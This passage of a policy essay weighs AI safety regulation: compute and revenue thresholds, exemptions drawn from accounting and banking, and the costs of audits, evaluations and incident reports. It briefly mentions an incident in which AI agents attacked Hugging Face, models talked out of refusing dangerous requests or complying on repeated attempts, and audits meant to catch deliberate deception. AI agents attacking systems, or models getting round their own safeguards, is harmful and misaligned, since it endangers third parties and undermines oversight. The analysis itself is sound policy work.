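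Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that even this relies too heavily on compute, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also objects that the thresholds ignore many techniques that improve a model without adding to its training compute. DeepSeek's R1 illustrates this problem well, and the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos describe make it worse.

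Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect filter, so they disagree mainly about how much its mistakes matter. A developer whose harmless model is caught has to pay for an unnecessary evaluation, while a dangerous model that is missed may be released without anyone testing it. A first filter should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses, which favours a low threshold with modest initial duties. Hooker's evidence counts more against a high threshold like California's, which places no duties on developers below it.

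Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but change how compute is counted. They want regulators to allow for savings of up to ten times when a developer reuses another model, so a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train could count as 2 × 10^26 and exceed California's threshold. They also want regulators to consider the compute a model uses to generate answers. Under the since-rescinded US executive order, they would have counted fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute.

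The adjusted count would be fairer but harder to check. A regulator can estimate the size of a training run from the chips used and the time it took, but needs the developer's records to tell whether the training data came from another model. A developer that copied a rival's model without permission has a strong reason to hide that it did so. The size of the adjustment is also uncertain, since a ten-fold saving is an upper estimate and many developers will save less.

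In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute and cost thresholds as part of a broader argument that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks. They argue that waiting for firm proof of harm can prevent anyone from collecting it. On that view, a threshold is useful if it selects models worth studying at companies that can afford to supply the information, even if it doesn't separate dangerous models from safe ones.

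That defence justifies a duty to test a model or document its training, but it is weaker for an expensive safeguard, which should depend on a demonstrated danger. It also does little to justify California's extra revenue test, because we know least about developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

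## Applying the evidence to AI evaluations and incident reports

No researcher has yet measured what happens when a law exempts small AI developers from safety evaluations. Lawmakers therefore have to reason from exemptions in accounting and banking, which differ in what duties they removed, whom they put at risk and how well researchers measured their effects.

| Exemption | What it removed | What stayed | Size measure | Who bore the harm | Measured effect | Strength of the evidence |
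|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small US listed companies, permanent from 2010 | Auditor attestation | Management assessment, ordinary audit | Public float | Shareholders | More false reports of good controls; losses of the same order as the savings | Moderate |
| Newly listed US companies, 2012 | Attestation for up to five years, some disclosures | Management assessment, ordinary audit | Revenue, float and time since listing | New shareholders | Shares sold more cheaply at listing; more investment afterwards | Weak for attestation alone |
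| Low-revenue US companies, 2020 | Auditor attestation | Management assessment, ordinary audit | Revenue and float | Shareholders | No detectable decline in the accounts | Good, but only against a large effect in the first few years |
| Smallest Swedish companies, 2010 | The whole audit | Duty to keep and file accounts | Staff, assets and turnover | Tax agency, suppliers, lenders | Auditors' crime reports almost stopped; reported turnover nearly 10 percent lower after four years | Strong on lost warnings, weak on tax evasion |
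| Mid-sized US banks, 2018–19 | Some stress tests, the full liquidity rule, early intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision | Total assets | Other banks, which paid for the rescue | Later intensive supervision at SVB; possibly more risk elsewhere | Good on the delay, weak on risk |

In all three US accounting cases, an outside auditor still examined the accounts every year, and the damage researchers could measure was small or moderate. Sweden removed the auditor altogether, and the authorities lost a source of warnings that nothing replaced. An exemption probably does less harm when another check on the same problem remains, though five cases cannot establish a rule, especially when the firms were so different.

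The exempt companies that McCallen and colleagues studied still had two other checks. California and New York leave frontier developers below the revenue threshold with no such check, so the lack of any detectable decline at the exempt companies is weak support for exempting an AI developer from every kind of testing.

### Matching the duties

A developer's own safety framework and the tests it runs on its models are together the closest AI counterpart of the management assessment, because in both cases a company judges its own procedures and publishes its conclusion.

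Outside evaluation corresponds to auditor attestation, and lawmakers have borrowed terms from auditing. The California Legislature's *SB 813* defines an AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Under the Illinois act, an auditor must assess a large developer's internal controls each year and identify material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

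An audit of procedures can miss a dangerous model, because a company may follow its safety framework exactly and still release something harmful if the framework sets the limit too high. In accounting, an ordinary audit addresses this problem by checking the figures themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want AI audits to examine both the models and the company, and they describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an outside team spends a few weeks testing one system and mostly trusts what the company says about it. At the second, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, for instance by repeating the company's tests and confirming that it followed its release rules. The second level is the nearest to attestation, because a few weeks of testing cannot reveal whether a company's practice differs from its documents. The two highest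 levels are meant to detect deliberate deception and are not yet feasible.

A material weakness is like a disclosed safeguard failure, such as the discovery that users can easily talk a model out of refusing dangerous requests. Both can exist before any harm occurs. GAO notes that managers of a listed company who know of a material weakness cannot declare their controls effective. AI developers have no comparable rule. In California, a frontier developer must report a failed safeguard only if it leads to one of the four kinds of reportable incident.

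A corrected safety claim is the AI counterpart of a restatement. For example, a developer might announce that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, then withdraw the statement after further tests. California and New York both prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer that tests little will make few claims and find few errors in them, so the most careful developers might have the most to correct. Counts of corrections would therefore have the same weakness as counts of restatements.

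### Where the comparison fails

Investors can protect themselves against an unaudited company by paying less for its shares. Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers*, found that small companies' share prices fell in November 2009 on the announcement that their exemption would become permanent. Most of the loss occurred at companies that had not volunteered for an attestation, though volunteers differ from other companies in many ways. The fall seems to conflict with the earlier finding that small companies gained value when the SEC gave them more time, but in both cases investors reacted to news about who would check the accounts. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the model's developer, in which case it could not have protected itself by paying less.

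The same difference weakens one of the better arguments against attestation. Allen and Lewis-Western testified that they found no improvement in the accounts of young, unprofitable companies after attestation began, though more mature companies did benefit. They suggest that young companies often have a few large owners, so there is less conflict between owners and managers for the rule to correct. Large owners have good reason to look for errors that would cost them money, but much less reason to look for dangers to strangers. An outside check on a young AI company might therefore add more than an outside check on a young drug company's accounts.

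AI evaluators also lack a settled method. US auditors have tested internal controls under essentially the same standard since 2007, whereas Bommasani and colleagues say that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform for sharing AI models, reports that a program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in one customer-service test. It also cites a case in which success fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the model had to succeed eight times in a row. In a safety test, a single run can understate the danger, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the fifth attempt. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but such standards are only beginning to appear for AI safety.

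Accounting errors are common enough for researchers to count them. One study that GAO reviewed covered 18,797 restatements over 25 years, 312 of them associated with fraud. AI catastrophes on the scale defined in the state laws are too rare to study this way. If 30 developers operated for five years without one, that record would still be consistent with each developer having up to about a 2 percent chance of causing one each year. Researchers would have to study safeguard failures and other near misses instead, and would need to know how often these lead to catastrophe.

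Finally, revenue does not limit the damage a model can do in the way that public float limits what shareholders can lose. A company with low revenue has fewer sales to record wrongly, but its model may be just as good at finding software vulnerabilities as a larger company's.

### What evaluations cost

Running a standard test can cost almost nothing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that a set of cybersecurity tasks cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek's R1, at April 2025 prices. The difference comes mostly from the prices the two companies charged for their models.

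Tests of AI agents cost more because the model takes many steps on each task. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a frontier model once through a well-known set of software repairs costs several hundred dollars, and a longer set can cost more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of the software-repair test had stayed roughly constant, although some models had cost thousands of dollars to test.

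Hugging Face reports that one research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent benchmarks once. That is about $4,400 per model, and running every test eight times to measure consistency would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model. Most of these benchmarks measure useful abilities. Testing for dangerous ones also requires specialists to design the tasks and try to defeat the safeguards (red-teaming). Prices for that work are mostly private because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, evaluators negotiate each contract separately and the terms often limit what they can disclose.

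Brundage and colleagues estimate that a complete outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level of assurance and $1 million or more at the next, and that the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain, and some of them work for organisations that evaluate models. Even so, the lower range overlaps with the cost of attestation. For example, a biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 to its internal costs.

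### What incident reports cost

The cost of writing an incident report is mainly staff time. If a report takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000. Investigating the incident can cost far more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in model credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This case was probably unusually demanding, and the state laws require a report, not an investigation on that scale.

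A developer also has to notice the incident. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), citing another source, says that running evaluation suites can easily take 10 to 15 percent of an organisation's spending on language models in live products. A developer could monitor far fewer than all of its model's steps. The cost also grows with use, so it is not especially burdensome for a small firm.

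The table sorts the duties from the highest fixed cost to the lowest.

| Duty | Estimated cost | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $300,000 to $600,000, or $1 million and up for a deeper one | Mostly fixed, because auditors must learn how the company works |
| Written safety framework | Staff and legal time | High in the first year, then lower |
| Developer's own tests | About $4,400 to $36,000 to run nine agent benchmarks on one model, plus staff | Grows with the number of models and the price of running them |
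| Monitoring in use | Perhaps 10 to 15 percent of spending on model use | Grows with use once the system exists |
| Incident reports | A few thousand dollars each, without an investigation | Grows with the number of incidents |
| Basic transparency report | Hours of staff time | Small for every developer |

Fixed cost is a serious argument against requiring every small developer to hire an outside auditor, but a poor one against requiring incident reports or a frontier developer's own tests. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. Even the $36,000 set of tests would add less than 0.1 percent to the lower figure, though specialist staff would raise the total.

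### When an evaluation pays for itself

As in the earlier cost formula, r is the share of failures prevented and L the loss from one failure. An evaluation that costs C a year is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a failure is higher than

C / (r·L).

Suppose the worst plausible failure at the start-up that drafts letters for dentists would cost $5 million, and a second outside evaluation of its supplier's model would prevent only 10 percent of such failures. At $450,000, the evaluation would be worthwhile only if the start-up had at least a 90 percent chance of such a failure every year.

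A low-revenue frontier developer might buy the same audit for the same price. Its worst failure could cause $1 billion in damage, the amount in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. If the audit prevents 30 percent of such failures, its expected benefit covers its price when the chance of one without the audit is at least 0.15 percent a year, or about 1 in 670.

Accounting offers some guidance on *r*. Ge and colleagues estimated that auditors would prevent about 38 percent of false reports of effective controls. A 2023 study that GAO reviewed found that 34 percent of companies that later restated their accounts had already received adverse opinions from their auditors. The 34 percent leaves out errors that auditors prevented, but it counts warnings that didn't stop the misstatement. AI evaluators' methods are less developed, so 30 percent is probably optimistic for them.

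The table varies the assumptions.

| Developer and evaluation | Cost (C) | Failures prevented (r) | Loss (L) | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, outside audit | $450,000 | 10% | $5 million | 90% |
| Start-up, own tests | $36,000 | 10% | $5 million | 7.2% |
| Start-up, own tests, larger possible loss | $36,000 | 10% | $50 million | 0.72% |
| Frontier developer, outside audit | $450,000 | 30% | $1 billion | 0.15% |
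| The same, with a much less effective audit | $450,000 | 3% | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| The same, with a release delay costing $5 million | $5.45 million | 30% | $1 billion | 1.8% |
| The same, with a larger catastrophe | $450,000 | 30% | $10 billion | 0.015% |

The result for the start-up is robust. Even if the audit prevented half of the start-up's failures, the break-even chance would be 18 percent. The result does not apply to a start-up that removes the model's safeguards, because the possible loss may then be as large as at a frontier developer.

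The frontier developer's result depends on whether its chance of failure is above or below 1 in 670, which nobody knows. Thirty such developers would have to operate for about 67 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that it was lower. The result also depends on how much harm the audit would prevent, which is also unknown. If a criminal could get the same help from another model that anyone can download, stopping one release prevents little, and the 3 percent row may be closer to the truth. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would wait to regulate until people understand AI's added risk compared with existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues reply that regulation can supply the missing evidence. Their reply is persuasive for cheap tests but less so for a $450,000 audit.

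If a deeper audit costs $1 million and prevents 40 percent of failures instead of 30 percent, the developer pays an extra $550,000 to prevent another 10 percent of failures. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure is above 0.55 percent, so a law could reasonably require the lighter audit but not the deeper one.

### Full exemption or self-assessment

Brundage and colleagues favour audits but accept that start-ups unable to afford the lightest one might not launch their products, which gives some support to ITIF's proposal to exempt very new businesses. The break-even figures support a full exemption from outside audits for most firms that adapt existing models.

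Opponents of broad AI rules also worry about firms that barely use AI. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence because it came from asking four language models. Rinehart's concern that the bill is too broad is better supported, since California's State Water Board had warned that it might cover Excel workbooks.

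A full exemption is much harder to defend for a company that trains its own frontier model, because no other developer has tested that model. Such an exemption could also slow the growth of an auditing industry. Sweden found it difficult to bring audits back after auditors had moved to other work, and AI auditors are already scarce. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that in early 2026 no organisation had formal approval to carry out outside assessments under the EU's AI Act.

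Requiring self-assessment without an outside check would follow the US accounting model. Casper and colleagues propose internal risk assessments among other duties. They argue that rules about how a company develops AI, such as keeping records, usually burden it less than rules about what it may build. The largest developers have already promised to carry out much of the proposal. Casper and colleagues also think that written records put pressure on companies to be careful, because courts and the public can later compare them with other developers' practice. Without a duty to keep records, a company may avoid writing down a danger in case the document appears in a lawsuit.

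For a low-revenue frontier developer, the benchmark runs in the table would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a $1 billion failure were about 1 in 2,800, even if they prevented only 10 percent of such failures. The point about existing promises is weaker here, because newer and smaller developers may not have made any. The duties that Casper and colleagues call light also include independent risk assessments, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

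Brundage and colleagues argue that a company should not check its own work, given how badly this has gone in other industries. Self-assessment did improve small companies' accounts, but those companies also had an auditor who checked the accounts directly. A developer that publishes a favourable test result may have used weak questions or stopped testing too early, and readers would have no way to tell. A regulator could reduce this problem at low cost by requiring developers to keep the full test records and inspecting a few at random.

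### Delaying the duty

Allen and Lewis-Western ask lawmakers to consider a company's stage of development as well as its size. They found that after attestation began, young companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents, and those patents led to less further innovation. They attribute part of this to the central control and formal procedures that attestation encourages. The companies had an average market value of $564 million, so they were not tiny. If a safety audit had a similar effect on an AI developer, it would cost the developer much more than the auditor's fee, as in the table's row with a release delay.

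Illinois gives a developer that has just become large at least 90 days before its first audit, but Cooley advises developers to begin preparing sooner because audit-ready procedures may take a long time to build. A few months of preparation therefore seems reasonable even for a well-funded company.

A delay of several years carries more risk. SVB outgrew its controls while waiting for its first Federal Reserve stress test, and AI companies can change faster than banks. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4 less than two years later, so a two-year delay that started with V3 would have covered both. A grace period could instead end at the next major release, or it could apply only to the written framework and the outside audit, with the developer's own tests starting immediately.

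### Triggers based on capability

Brundage and colleagues would apply audits to general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. All of these systems would need at least the lowest level of assurance, and the most advanced companies should aim for the next level. One possible definition they suggest for that group is companies that have recently produced a system within three months of the best. Whether a company faced an audit would depend on its model's performance rather than its revenue, so even a start-up with no revenue could face one.

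They point out several problems with their own test. If progress slowed, the latest systems would be only slightly better than those from a year ago, and very few would qualify. A specialised biology model could be dangerous despite poor general scores. A model would also leave the regulated group as better ones appeared, even though its dangerous abilities hadn't changed. Fixed tests of particular abilities would avoid that last problem, but someone would have to keep deciding which scores matter.

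A developer also cannot know whether its model meets a capability trigger without testing it. Regulators could require a cheap screening test first and an audit only for models that reach a set score. Suppose 100 developers each spend $36,000 to screen one model, and five of those models need a $450,000 audit. The total would be $5.85 million, compared with $45 million to audit all 100 models.

Those savings depend on an honest and competent screening test. A developer that wants to avoid the audit has a reason to test its model badly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, where the costs tempt firms to get around the requirements and the fines push them to comply with the letter of the law. Some abilities also appear only when skilled testers draw them out, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even an outside audit may miss these at its lightest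 level. It would help to set a low score as the trigger for an audit and have outsiders occasionally repeat the test.

### Public money and shared tests

Governments could pay for the evaluation, so that small developers would still be checked but would not bear the fixed cost. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by governments, by insurers or through an industry levy as alternatives to letting developers pay their own auditors. They worry that auditors who compete for a company's business will approve whatever it does, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A levy of only 0.01 percent of revenue on developers with combined sales of $50 billion would raise $5 million a year, enough for about 11 of the $450,000 audits.

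The shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle than the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred specialists worldwide work full-time on independent frontier AI safety evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public evaluators, has just over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. An agency with too few evaluators would have to choose which models to test, and it might reasonably start with the most widely used, leaving small developers until last. Taxpayers may also object to covering the safety costs of a company that has raised billions from investors, though that objection is much weaker for a university spin-off with little money.

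The EU relies mainly on standards and on assessments that companies arrange, rather than having public authorities evaluate and approve each high-risk system. Its regulatory sandboxes give small firms some direct help, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies problems with the authorities' capacity and coordination and with attracting companies. The EU also offers standard templates and an online compliance checker, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when a medical device uses AI, one outside organisation can carry out both the device assessment and the AI assessment if it is approved for both.

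Hugging Face proposes sharing test results. Laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, then publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. If they shared the detailed results in a common format, a start-up could use existing results for its supplier's model and pay only to test what it had changed. Researchers have also cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order, but for agent tests they have cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

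A shortened test that ranks models correctly may still omit the question that would reveal a dangerous ability. Publishing every question also lets developers train their models to pass, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some of their methods private. Shared templates and public results therefore suit start-ups that adapt a model others have already tested. A new frontier model also needs to be tested on some questions its developer has never seen.
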